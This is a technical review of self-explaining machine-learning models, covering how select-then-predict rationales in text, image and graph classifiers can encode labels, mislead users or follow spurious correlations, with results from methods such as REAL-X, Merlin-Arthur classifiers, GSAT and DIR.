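A selection can depend on the whole input without encoding. If every photograph contains exactly one bird and the selector always shows the region with the bird, the content of that region is enough to determine that the selector would choose it. Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The displayed values must not determine whether the selector would choose these features, and the choice must provide information about the label that the values don't. A selector that switches between two features according to irrelevant noise meets the first condition but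 not the second.

### Position, prediction and control flow

Encoding by position uses features whose values reveal little or nothing about the label, as L2X did with its single pixels. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a model must distinguish pneumonia from a cold. The selector shows the patient's height if pneumonia is more likely and the patient's hair colour if it isn't. Neither value matters medically, but the predictor can infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

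Encoding by prediction is harder to notice because the selected feature points to the label. The selector predicts the label from the whole input, then shows whatever best suggests it. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the selector can recognise a bad review from "not great" and show "terrible", which describes the day. In a photograph, it could recognise a water bird by its bill and then show the lake. A lake normally only makes a water bird likely, but if the selector shows the lake only after recognising a water bird, the selection makes the label certain.

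*Don't be fooled* (2023), by Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, proves that a similar problem can arise in explanations computed for a predicted class. These explanations may include the features that support the class and omit those that count against it, which makes the class look more probable than it is.

In encoding by control flow, the selected features determine the label, but a feature left out of the selection determines which features do so. Puli and colleagues built an image version of this, with a picture of a cat or dog in the upper right corner and another in the lower right. A colour on the left determines which picture supplies the label. A selector that shows only that picture hides the role of the colour.

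### Signs of encoding in text models

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested how much masks alone reveal about a select-then-predict model's decisions. They trained a new classifier to predict each decision from only the positions of the selected words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was correct on 69.1 percent of film reviews, where chance was 50 percent, and on 41.4 percent of news articles, where chance was 25 percent. On a set of medical texts, it did no better than chance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, because a selector that picks out real evidence can also produce different mask shapes for different classes.

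Selections can become linked to labels even if the selector is trained without the labels. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to keep about 10 percent of the words in beer reviews, with no reward for good predictions. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58 percent accurate on the same words, so the words contained little real evidence. The predictor did poorly on unseen reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. Joint training would reward the selector for producing more of these patterns, which could then become a code for the label. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model's entire rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

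### A predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X keeps its predictor from learning a code by training it on random masks. A fair coin flip *r* decides whether each feature stays:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\mathrm{pred}}(y\mid m(x,r);\theta)\big]$$

If the predictor learns perfectly, it outputs the true probability of the label given any set of displayed values, and the positions of the hidden features add no information. In the three-bit example, it outputs 0.7 when it receives *a* = 1.

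On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 percent with its own predictor and 86.7 percent with the separate classifier that revealed the problem with L2X. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 percent. REAL-X also selected the deciding feature every time in the three artificial datasets. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

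The guarantee assumes a predictor that is accurate for every possible selection, but random masks rarely produce small ones. If each of 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, about 392 remain, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor almost never trains on a selection of a few dozen pixels. *Explainability as statistical inference* adds that when masked pixels are replaced with a constant, the predictor has to learn a function with sudden jumps, which networks approximate poorly. This may contribute to REAL-X's weaker accuracy on natural images.

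The predictor's errors can also lead the selector to encode the label again. Puli and colleagues describe a predictor that wrongly predicts "yes" whenever it receives one meaningless feature and "no" whenever it receives another. A selector trained with this predictor would learn to select the first feature for every input labeled "yes" and the second for every input labeled "no".

A strict size limit causes encoding even if the predictor is perfect. If the selector may show only one of the three bits, the best selection encodes by showing *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* otherwise. Its average log-likelihood is −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing *a* and −0.69 for always showing *c*. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, it hid the control-flow feature for at least 80 percent of inputs. When they limited it to one patch in the cat and dog pictures,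 it hid the control-flow feature in every image. REAL-X stops its predictor from decoding the selection, but hidden features can still determine what the selector shows. Puli and colleagues prove that the best selection for a perfect predictor of this kind doesn't encode if the rationale may be as large as necessary.

### Filling the gaps with samples

*Explainability as statistical inference*, by Senetaire and colleagues, treats the mask as an unobserved variable in a statistical model, LEX, and fits the model by maximum likelihood. For one training example, the likelihood is

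$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[p(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

The selector draws a mask *s*. A generative model, given only the selected features, fills in the others to produce the input *x̃*. The model's prediction is the average over many masks and fillings. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the text model of Lei and colleagues fit this framework but differ in how they select, fill and train.

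The predictor receives only the filled-in image, so it can't locate the mask from black areas. In the three-bit example, suppose the selector shows *a* = 1 and the generator fills in *b* and *c* by coin flips. A predictor that knows the true rule then gives an average probability of 0.7, which is what the displayed bit supports. Visible seams or unlikely fillings would still reveal the mask. Sampling also doesn't solve the problem caused by the size limit. If the selector may show only one bit, choosing it according to *c* still gives the highest likelihood.

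Senetaire and colleagues tested LEX on images with a handwritten digit on one side and an item of clothing on the other, in random order. The label was the digit, so they took any selection of pixels on the clothing side as a sign that the predictor was using the mask. With about 10 percent of the pixels selected, LEX placed fewer of them on the clothing than versions that filled in the unselected pixels the way L2X or REAL-X does, and its accuracy remained high. The test can't detect whether the selector encodes the label in the positions of the pixels it selects on the digit's side. On photographs of faces labelled by whether the person was smiling, filling the gaps with generated values worked about as well as filling them with a constant.

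### A second selector that tries to mislead

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversarial selector. The predictor, Arthur, can output a class or "don't know". One selector, Merlin, picks part of the input to make Arthur output the correct class. The adversarial selector, Morgana, picks part of the same input to make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur receives the selection but not the identity of the selector that made it.

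Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and photographs of both contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. But Morgana could then show Arthur the sky in a photograph of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

Morgana also exposes encoding by control flow. In a version of the three-bit example without noise, Arthur would always be right if it trusted the bit Merlin showed. But whenever *a* and *b* differ, which is half the time, Morgana could show the other bit and make Arthur answer wrongly.

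Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a numerical guarantee. The precision of a selection is the probability that another input containing the same selected values has the same label. With two equally common classes, values that reveal nothing have a precision of 0.5. Let ε_c be the highest error rate in either class when Merlin selects, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana produces the wrong class. Merlin's average precision is then at least

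$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

*B* is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one. α measures how often Morgana finds a convincing selection in inputs that contain one, compared with Merlin. If both error rates are 0.05 and the other three quantities are 1, the precision is at least 0.90.

The remaining quantity, κ, measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class has six images that each show a different fish and one image that shows six different fruits. The other class has six images that each show one of the fruits and one image that shows all the fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Morgana can exploit this only in the two images that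 show all the fish or all the fruits. Here κ is 6, and with the same error rates as before, the guarantee drops from 0.90 to 0.71.

The theorem doesn't require perfect players or independent features, but it applies only to two classes and assumes that every input has one correct label. Completeness (Merlin's success rate) and soundness (Arthur's resistance to Morgana) can both be measured on test data, but there is no practical way to check that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if κ is large, Merlin would find it hard to discover features that exploit it. Morgana must also be about as capable as Merlin, since a weak Morgana would fail to expose a code that passes the label to Arthur.

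"Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers" tests whether the system can conceal a bias, using census data with twelve features. The classifier had to accept only men. Merlin, the cooperative selector, could show it one feature, with a penalty for showing "sex". Without Morgana, the adversarial selector, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the choice of feature gave away the label. When soundness had to be at least 90 percent, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45 percent. On pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed level, though the guarantee was weak for very small masks.

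Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent for text and graphs. The opponent searches for selections that make the predictor choose a wrong class, and they train the predictor to give all classes equal probability on those selections. They report better results than recent select-then-predict methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

### A selector that sees only what it has shown

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, restrict the selector instead. They object that random masking reduces encoding in practice without removing its cause, which is that the selector sees features it doesn't show. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits, so a perfect prediction should require both:

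| Bits | Selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First bit: 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second bit: 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second bit: 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The selector never shows more than one bit, but the predictor can always recover both bits and the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this feature leakage and label leakage. They prove that a selector avoids both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection shows. This condition is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition. For example, a selector that switches between two features according to irrelevant noise leaks information about the noise without encoding the label.

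Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps. It starts with everything hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features revealed so far and either stops or reveals more. It can't hide a feature again once it has revealed it. With the three bits, it could reveal *c* first and then *a* or *b*. The guarantee holds for any selector and predictor, however well they are trained. But the first step can't depend on the input. In a photograph, SUWR would have to search for the bird patch by patch, and every patch it revealed would become part of the rationale.

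### The objection to opaque selectors

Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue that a select-then-predict model can be as opaque as any other network. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), they imagine a selector that contains an ordinary classifier, which first labels a review as positive or negative. The selector then shows the predictor the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to recover the label from the number of words. To disguise this, the selector could instead show the three most positive words for a positive label and the three most negative words for a negative one. A single network could learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the result would look like a normal select-then-predict model with sensible rationales. Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the vector that enters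 the last layer of an image classifier. The final prediction depends only on that vector, but nobody accepts it as an explanation, because the network that computed it is opaque.

They also tested whether people can understand real selectors. They replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms. When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 33.5 percent of cases for one model and 22.6 percent for another. In the less stable model, about 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. After seeing ten examples, graduate students tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, and guessing would give about 40. This shows that the selectors were hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they encoded the label.

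Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a similar problem using a review that calls a film about Iran interesting but says the reviewer was "disappointed" that it was so short. A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The model would appear to select and then predict, although the selector had already determined the label. A user who suspected that "Iran" had influenced the result could not confirm it from the rationale.

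One proposed solution reverses the order of selection and prediction. The predictor first classifies the full text, and the selector then looks for words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The rationale is evidence for a decision already made, much like the result of the preservation game, and the selector can't affect that decision. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come before prediction, and they object that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to text with missing words. The reversed order also gives up the main attraction of select-then-predict models, because the predictor sees the full text rather than only the selected words.

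Puli and colleagues' definition answers part of the objection. Both the disguised scheme and the "Iran" example are cases of encoding by prediction, because the selector's choice reveals more about the label than the displayed words do. An explanation that doesn't encode shows every informative feature used to make it. An opaque selector may still make choices nobody can explain. If a molecule contains two identical nitro groups, for example, the selector may show either one, but that choice doesn't conceal evidence about the label.

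Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantee holds for any strategy the selector, Merlin, might use, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the selector either. They suggest that an auditor could test a hiring system with the auditor's own Morgana. This would show whether the selected features are informative, but not why Merlin selected them over others.

Another solution is to give the selector no access to the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a rationale can serve as a summary under this condition, though they knew of no text model that met it. Some image models come close. For example, Aniraj and colleagues' segmentation network learned only from outlines, so its training did not reward encoding a bird's species. A bird's outline can still reveal its species, but that information comes from the bird itself and is visible to the user.

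## Subgraph explanations unrelated to the model's reasons

An image selector can encode the label in the position of a single pixel. Graph nodes have no fixed order, so a graph selector needs a different code, which it can build from nodes that occur in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* that several self-explainable GNNs can reach the lowest possible loss this way. They call the resulting explanations degenerate because the selected nodes let the predictor output the right label but are unrelated to how the whole model infers it.

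### A majority vote with four colours

Their main example is an artificial dataset, RBGV, with 5,000 graphs. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise. Since every graph has one green and one violet node, their presence provides no information about the label.

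Suppose a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red, and every graph also has one violet node and one green node. The selector receives the whole graph, so given 40 blue and 30 red nodes, it can compute that blue is in the majority and show only the violet node. For a graph without a blue majority, it shows only the green node. The predictor learns that violet means positive and green means negative, and the model is always right. But a user who sees a violet node for every positive graph would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, and would have no sign that the model compared the numbers of red and blue nodes. This is a case of encoding, since only the selector's choice of the violet node reveals the label.

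Such a model's accuracy proves that its explanations are unfaithful. If the model relied only on green and violet nodes, it could do no better than always predicting the more common class, because those nodes are the same in every graph. An accurate model must therefore use other nodes, which the explanation leaves out.

The two colours are also interchangeable. Another model could show green for positive graphs and violet for negative ones if its predictor learned the opposite rule.

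| | First model shows | First model predicts | Second model shows | Second model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 blue, 30 red | Violet | Positive | Green | Positive |
| 20 blue, 30 red | Green | Negative | Violet | Negative |

Both models are always right, but their users would draw opposite conclusions about what violet nodes do. Ten classes and ten such nodes can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, all equally accurate.

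### The theorem and its assumptions

The green and violet nodes form what Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set. This is a set of single nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. Write *z_y* for the anchor node assigned to class *y*, and φ(*G*) for the correct label of graph *G*. The selector *e* and predictor *g* in the theorem are

$$e(G)=z_{\phi(G)},\qquad g(z_y)=y.$$

The selector computes the label and outputs the matching node, and the predictor converts that node back into the label. The theorem states that this pair achieves the optimal true risk for five models. True risk is the average loss, including penalties, over all the graphs the data source could produce, so no other selector and predictor could do better, even with unlimited data. The five models are GSAT, GMT-lin, SMGNN, LRI (a relative of GSAT for geometric data) and CAL, which is designed to separate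 the causal part of a graph from the misleading part.

The proof assumes that the graph fully determines its label and that the dataset contains an anchor set. It also assumes a hard selector, which gives every node a score of 0 or 1 in SMGNN and CAL. In the other three models, it gives every node a score of either 1 or *r*, the neutral score under GSAT's penalty. The selector must also give at least one node a score of 1.

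GSAT's penalty shows why the losses allow such solutions. The theorem applies the penalty to nodes instead of edges, so each node scored 1 adds λ ln(1/*r*) to the loss, where λ is the penalty weight. Under the assumptions, the penalty is therefore smallest when a single node is selected. The predictor is always right and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero and the total loss is λ ln(1/*r*), the lowest possible.

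In their RBGV experiments, Azzolin and colleagues set *r* to 0.3 and λ to 0.1. For the graph with 40 blue and 30 red nodes, the penalties are:

| Nodes scored 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The violet node | 0.12 |
| One blue node | 0.12 |
| 31 blue nodes | 3.7 |
| All 72 nodes | 8.7 |

The 31 blue nodes would make a good explanation because there are only 30 red nodes, so the label stays positive whatever other parts of the graph are added. But their penalty is 31 times that of the violet node, and they can't improve a prediction that is already perfect. A single blue node has the same penalty as the violet one. The loss thus favours small explanations, whether or not their nodes count towards the label.

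The proof doesn't exactly match GSAT's training. It lets the predictor compare the scores of the two anchor nodes, whereas GSAT trains its predictor on random draws. If the violet node has a score of 1 and the green node a score of 0.3, a fully hard draw contains both nodes 30 percent of the time, and such a draw doesn't show which one the selector chose. The selector could prevent this by lowering the green node's score to 0, which would raise the penalty from 0.12 to about 0.16, still far below 3.7. A degenerate solution with a low penalty therefore still exists, though it isn't exactly the one in the proof.

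SMGNN's size penalty leads to the same result more directly, because the cheapest rationale that isn't empty is a single node.

CAL has no size penalty. It trains one classifier to predict the label from the rationale, a second to give all classes equal probability when it receives the complement, and a third to predict the same label from the sum of the rationale's vector and the vector of a different graph's complement. All three losses can be zero with an anchor node as the rationale if the network that processes complements outputs zeros for every graph. The second classifier can then only output equal probabilities, and adding the complement's vector doesn't change the third classifier's input.

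The predictor in this scheme is easy to learn because a single linear layer can tell a green node from a violet one. The selector must infer the label from the whole graph, which is harder. The scheme therefore needs a selector that could classify the graph on its own, like the hidden classifier that Zheng and colleagues imagined inside a text selector.

### From single nodes to subgraphs

Few real datasets have a node that is identical in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues extend the analysis to subgraphs that occur in only some graphs. They assign each subgraph in a collection to exactly one class, and require every graph to contain at least one subgraph assigned to its own class. The selector then selects the smallest such subgraph, and the predictor predicts the class assigned to it.

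A second theorem compares this scheme with showing the correct explanation. If the correct explanation for each class is at least as large as the largest subgraph in that class's group, the scheme's true risk is no higher than the correct explanation's for all five models. For CAL the two risks are always equal, because its loss doesn't depend on size. The proof uses only the size of the correct explanation, so it also applies to other reasonable explanations, including one that shows a spurious correlation the model relies on.

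A nitro group, for example, has three atoms. With GSAT's default *r* of 0.7 and λ = 1, selecting the group adds 1.07 to the loss, while selecting one carbon atom adds 0.36. If a model could select a carbon atom to signal "mutagenic" and a hydrogen atom to signal "harmless", its loss would be lower than if it selected the nitro group, even though almost every organic molecule contains both elements.

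Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the extension with a version of the majority vote in which graphs also contain small shapes. Every graph has a clique of six nodes, a group of nodes all connected to each other. Positive graphs also contain a star, a triangle or both, and negative graphs may contain these too. A degenerate model gives the clique as its explanation for negative graphs and the star or triangle for positive ones. A graph with neither a star nor a triangle must be negative, so Azzolin and colleagues are not quite right to call the shapes uninformative. The shapes would be uninformative only if they were equally common in both classes.

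Degenerate explanations, like those in the four-colour example, also differ from fragile ones, which change after a tiny edit to the input. Suppose a positive graph contains a star but no triangle, so the model shows the star. Connecting two of the star's outer nodes creates a triangle, and because the triangle is smaller, the model now shows that instead, although the prediction stays the same. In the four-colour example, the explanation changes only if the majority does. It is stable but still unrelated to the model's reasons, so testing it with small edits would not expose the problem.

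### What ordinary training produces

The theorems show that degenerate solutions are among the best available, but training may not find them, since gradient descent may settle on a different optimum or never reach one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses on four datasets. The theorems don't cover DIR because it keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of penalizing size. One dataset, SST2P, is a variant of Graph-SST2 in which every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop. These two marks are isolated nodes with fixed features, so they form an anchor set.

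The table gives the average test accuracy in percent and describes what the models selected. Most of the descriptions are based on a single training run.

| | RBGV | MNIST-75sp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100.0: one red or one blue node | 94.7: the digit and some background | 80.6: individual atoms | 84.0: the whole graph |
| SMGNN | 98.9: green and violet, or nothing | 86.8: background | 77.9: individual atoms | 83.0: emotional words |
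| DIR | 98.0: violet, or one blue node | 20.0: not examined | 53.5: not examined | 82.5: punctuation and common words |

On RBGV, all three models were at least 98 percent accurate, but none of their explanations revealed how they reached their predictions. DIR could keep only 1 percent of the nodes, usually a single node. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues examined, it selected the violet node for negative graphs and roughly one blue node for positive ones. SMGNN selected both the green and the violet node for negative graphs and gave every node in positive graphs a score of zero. These empty rationales violate the theorem's assumption that a rationale can't be empty, but they still encode the label, because the predictor can classify a graph by whether it receives any nodes.

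GSAT's selections on RBGV look more sensible, with about one red node for negative graphs and one blue node for positive ones. But a graph with 40 blue and 30 red nodes contains both colours, so a single blue node doesn't show which colour is in the majority. The selector must have compared the two colours before choosing it. A user would correctly learn that blue nodes are linked to positive labels, but not that the label depends on a comparison.

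The explanations on SST2P ranged from informative to useless. SMGNN picked out words such as "worst", "preachy" and "poorly" in negative reviews. DIR, limited to 10 percent of the nodes, marked the comma and the full stop in negative reviews and words such as "and", "it" and "of" in positive ones. GSAT gave every node a score close to 1, so its explanation was the entire sentence, which doesn't narrow down what mattered. That explanation is also far from optimal under the loss in the proof. For a sentence with 15 nodes, the penalty would be 5.4, compared with 0.36 for a single node. Training can therefore end up far from the solutions in the theorem.

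GSAT and SMGNN tended to highlight individual atoms of common elements on MUTAG, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for both classes. These cases are harder to judge because nobody knows the complete rule for which molecules cause mutations.

### Background pixels on MNIST-75sp

Among datasets not designed for the purpose, MNIST-75sp shows the clearest contrast between GSAT and SMGNN. GSAT's explanation AUC was 82.5, so it usually ranked the digit above the background. SMGNN's was 43.2, slightly worse than random scores, although its accuracy was 86.8 percent. Azzolin and colleagues' own faithfulness test rejected 2.4 percent of GSAT's explanations and 99.5 percent of SMGNN's.

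The SMGNN result needs some caution because its AUC had a standard deviation of 18.5 points across runs, so some runs may have ranked the digit above the background. SMGNN's scores had also collapsed towards zero or stayed below 0.5, the threshold for showing a node to the user, so Azzolin and colleagues rescaled the scores in each graph to range from 0 to 1. This can make tiny differences between scores look like a confident selection. For example, if a graph's original scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.02, a node with a score of 0.015 would be rescaled to 0.75 and appear in the explanation.

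The low scores don't show how the label reached the predictor. The predictor may have read a code from the background nodes, as in the theorem, or it may have used the digit itself. SMGNN multiplies node features by soft scores, so a digit with scores near zero is dimmed rather than removed. The networks in this experiment also used batch normalization, which could make the dimmed digit readable again by rescaling the values in each layer to a standard range. The displayed background would be misleading in both cases. Removing unselected nodes completely would stop the predictor from using the digit, but not from reading a code.

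Azzolin and colleagues also show that someone who controls the training can plant degenerate explanations deliberately while keeping accuracy largely intact.

### Sparsity settings

Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that encourage small explanations, as long as accuracy didn't drop much. On MNIST-75sp, they raised the weight of SMGNN's size penalty from 0.01 to 1, and accuracy fell from 89.9 to 86.8 percent. So the background explanations come from a model penalized heavily for large explanations, and they don't show what it would select with the weaker penalty. The researchers kept GSAT's usual settings on all four datasets.

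DIR's budget matters even more. Azzolin and colleagues cut it from 50 to 1 percent of the nodes on RBGV and from 60 to 10 percent on SST2P, and accuracy fell by only about two points on each. With one node per graph, DIR could not show a majority, so it could stay accurate only if the selector's choice of node encoded the label. Puli and colleagues found that strict limits have the same effect in other kinds of data. On MUTAG, however, DIR's accuracy was 53.5 percent with the small budget and 76.1 percent with a larger one. A limit that is too tight can therefore also stop a model from learning at all, though this failure, unlike the encoding, is visible in the accuracy.

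Loosening the limit brings back the redundant edges that Tai and colleagues found under weak penalties. Their later paper, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, attributes the degenerate explanations to overly strong sparsity, which suggests that a moderate setting would avoid both problems. Their tests of SMGNN on BA-2Motifs seem to support this. Accuracy had already slipped to about 93 percent at half the strongest penalty, which gave some warning before the sharp drop.

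A moderate setting doesn't remove the degenerate solution. In the theorem, that solution is optimal for any positive penalty weight because it combines perfect predictions with the smallest possible rationale. It is also optimal for CAL, which has no size penalty, although larger explanations are then equally good. A weaker penalty only reduces the degenerate solution's advantage over the alternatives. The choice of task probably matters too. RBGV has no small subgraph that could show the real reason. In contrast, a few emotional words can explain a sentence's sentiment, and SMGNN did find such words. Four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern.

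### Remedies from text and later work on graphs

Several remedies for encoding in text and images don't transfer easily to graphs. Azzolin and colleagues object to the random masks of REAL-X because deleting random nodes can change a graph's true label. If each node of the graph with 40 blue and 30 red nodes has a 50 percent chance of being kept, blue loses its majority about 14 percent of the time, but the training label remains positive. A predictor could learn to output probabilities that allow for this, but its input wouldn't show how many nodes are missing, because deleted nodes leave no gap in a graph.

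They also doubt that an adversary would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues train the predictor against misleading selections, but their method assumes that the real evidence for a class is more common in that class. This is reasonable for words, but a negative RBGV graph can contain any number of blue nodes if it has at least as many red ones. Others have proposed, for text, that the selector and predictor share a network. GSAT already does this, and it still selected single red or blue nodes on RBGV.

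The self-consistency training of Tai and colleagues, which rewards a selector for choosing its own explanation again, would reject only one of the two explanations in the four-colour example. A graph with only the violet node has no blue majority, so the selector would not select that node, which stands for a positive label. The green node would pass, because a graph without red or blue nodes counts as negative. But fine-tuning could also teach the selector to keep a violet node whenever it receives nothing else. Both explanations would then be self-consistent, even though the selector would still be using the same code.

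Degenerate explanations also undermine attempts to correct a model through its explanations. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) have experts mark which nodes a classifier should and shouldn't rely on, then fine-tune it accordingly. They warn that such corrections may not help if the explanation doesn't capture the model's reasoning. If an expert saw a violet node and told the model to ignore violet nodes, the selector could switch to another code without changing how it infers the label. Younesian and colleagues tested only ordinary GNNs with gradient-based explanations, and left self-explainable GNNs to future work.

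## Rationales that follow spurious correlations

If most water birds in the training photographs are on water, a patch of lake predicts the label no matter how it was selected. The correlation is spurious because a lake doesn't make a bird a water bird. The model doesn't need a code like the one in which a violet node stands for "positive" and predicts the label only because the selector chose it.

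If the model relies on the lake to classify a water bird, a rationale that selects the lake is faithful, but it misleads someone who wants to know what makes the bird a water bird. To get a rationale that shows the cause, researchers have to change what the model relies on. iFAM does this for images by hiding the background. Methods for graphs have mostly looked for the subgraph whose relation to the label stays the same when the rest of the graph changes.

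### Houses on ladders

Spurious-Motif, the dataset of shapes attached to bases, comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*. For a graph whose motif (the shape that determines the label) is *C*, the probability of each base *S* in the training data is

$$P(S)=b\cdot\mathbf 1[S=C]+\tfrac{1-b}{2}\cdot\mathbf 1[S\neq C],$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Trees match cycles, ladders match houses and wheels match cranes. At *b* = 1/3 the base says nothing about the motif, and at *b* = 1 it determines the motif. With *b* = 0.9, about 2,700 of 3,000 training graphs with a house have a ladder as their base, 150 have a tree and 150 have a wheel. A classifier that looks only at the base is right 90 percent of the time in training and 33 percent of the time in testing, where the pairing is random.

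A classifier that recognises the motif would always be right, so the joint objective favours the motif. Training may never produce a classifier that does this, because the base is easier to learn. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, point out that a house and a cycle differ by a single edge. The test graphs in the original dataset are also much larger than the training graphs, averaging 89 nodes rather than 25, so a wrong answer can come from the change in size as well as from the spurious correlation.

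### DIR step by step

Wu and colleagues' method, DIR, assumes that every graph consists of a part *C* that causes the label *Y* and a remainder *S* that doesn't:

$$Y=f_Y(C),\qquad Y\perp S\mid C$$

The second condition means that *S* provides no further information about the label once *C* is known. *S* and *C* may still be correlated, as houses and ladders are. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that *P(Y | C)* is the same in every environment, where an environment is a set of data collected under particular conditions. The relation between *S* and the label can change between environments, so the cause should be the part whose relation to the label never changes.

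A training set rarely comes divided into environments, so DIR creates artificial ones by swapping complements between graphs:

1. The selector computes a vector for each node and scores each edge by the product of its endpoints' vectors. It keeps a fixed share of the edges as the rationale, 25 percent on Spurious-Motif.
2. DIR stores the complements of all graphs and pairs each rationale with complements from other graphs.
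3. A second GNN processes rationale and complement separately, and each has its own classifier. DIR multiplies the rationale's class scores by weights between 0 and 1 computed from the complement's scores.
4. For each complement *s*, DIR calculates the average loss *R* over the rationales paired with it, and minimises

$$\mathbb E_s[R(s)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s[R(s)].$$

The multiplication makes training focus on graphs that contradict the shortcut. Suppose a rationale containing a house gives "house" a score of 2 and "crane" a score of 1. If the complement is a ladder, the complement's classifier might multiply these scores by 0.9 and 0.2. The probability of "house" is then 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the complement is a wheel, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.9, which lowers the probability to 0.38 and raises the loss to 0.97. The rationale's classifier must learn to recognise the house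 more clearly to reduce that loss. At test time, DIR uses only the rationale's classifier.

The variance term penalizes a rationale that works well with some complements and badly with others. Suppose one rationale has losses of 0.10 and 0.50 with two complements, and another has a loss of 0.32 with both. The means are 0.30 and 0.32, and the variances are 0.04 and 0. Training favours the stable rationale with λ = 1 and the other rationale with λ = 0.01, the value Wu and colleagues used on Spurious-Motif.

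Wu and colleagues prove that the true rule satisfies their objective if the model already has the true cause, and that no other rule does if only one part of the graph can be the cause. They prove uniqueness only among predictors that receive this cause, so the proof doesn't rule out a selector that chooses the base.

DIR also does not prevent encoding. It swaps complements only after the selector has processed the whole graph and selected a subgraph, so a code such as the violet node predicts the label equally well with every complement. This is consistent with the degenerate selections that DIR made when it could keep very few nodes.

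### DIR's results

The table shows accuracy in percent on Spurious-Motif, where guessing would give 33.3.

| | Balanced | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

DIR is more accurate than the ordinary GNN at every setting, but it already leads by four points on balanced data, where there is no spurious correlation to remove. Its lead grows to only 6.3 points at *b* = 0.9. The ordinary GNN's accuracy is 43 percent on balanced data, so most of its errors must have another cause, such as the larger test graphs.

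The rationales were poor. On balanced data, 26 percent of DIR's five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif, and at *b* = 0.9 only 19 percent did. The best competing method scored 22 and 15 percent. At *b* = 0.7, GNNExplainer scored 17 percent on the ordinary GNN, while DIR scored 25 percent. Wu and colleagues take GNNExplainer's low score as evidence that the ordinary GNN had learned the shortcut and that the explanations showed this correctly. The score alone can't confirm that, because inaccurate explanations of the GNN would also score low.

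For every method on Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues used accuracy on validation graphs without the spurious correlation to decide when to stop training. Real datasets rarely include such graphs, so practitioners would usually have to use validation data with the same spurious correlation as the training data.

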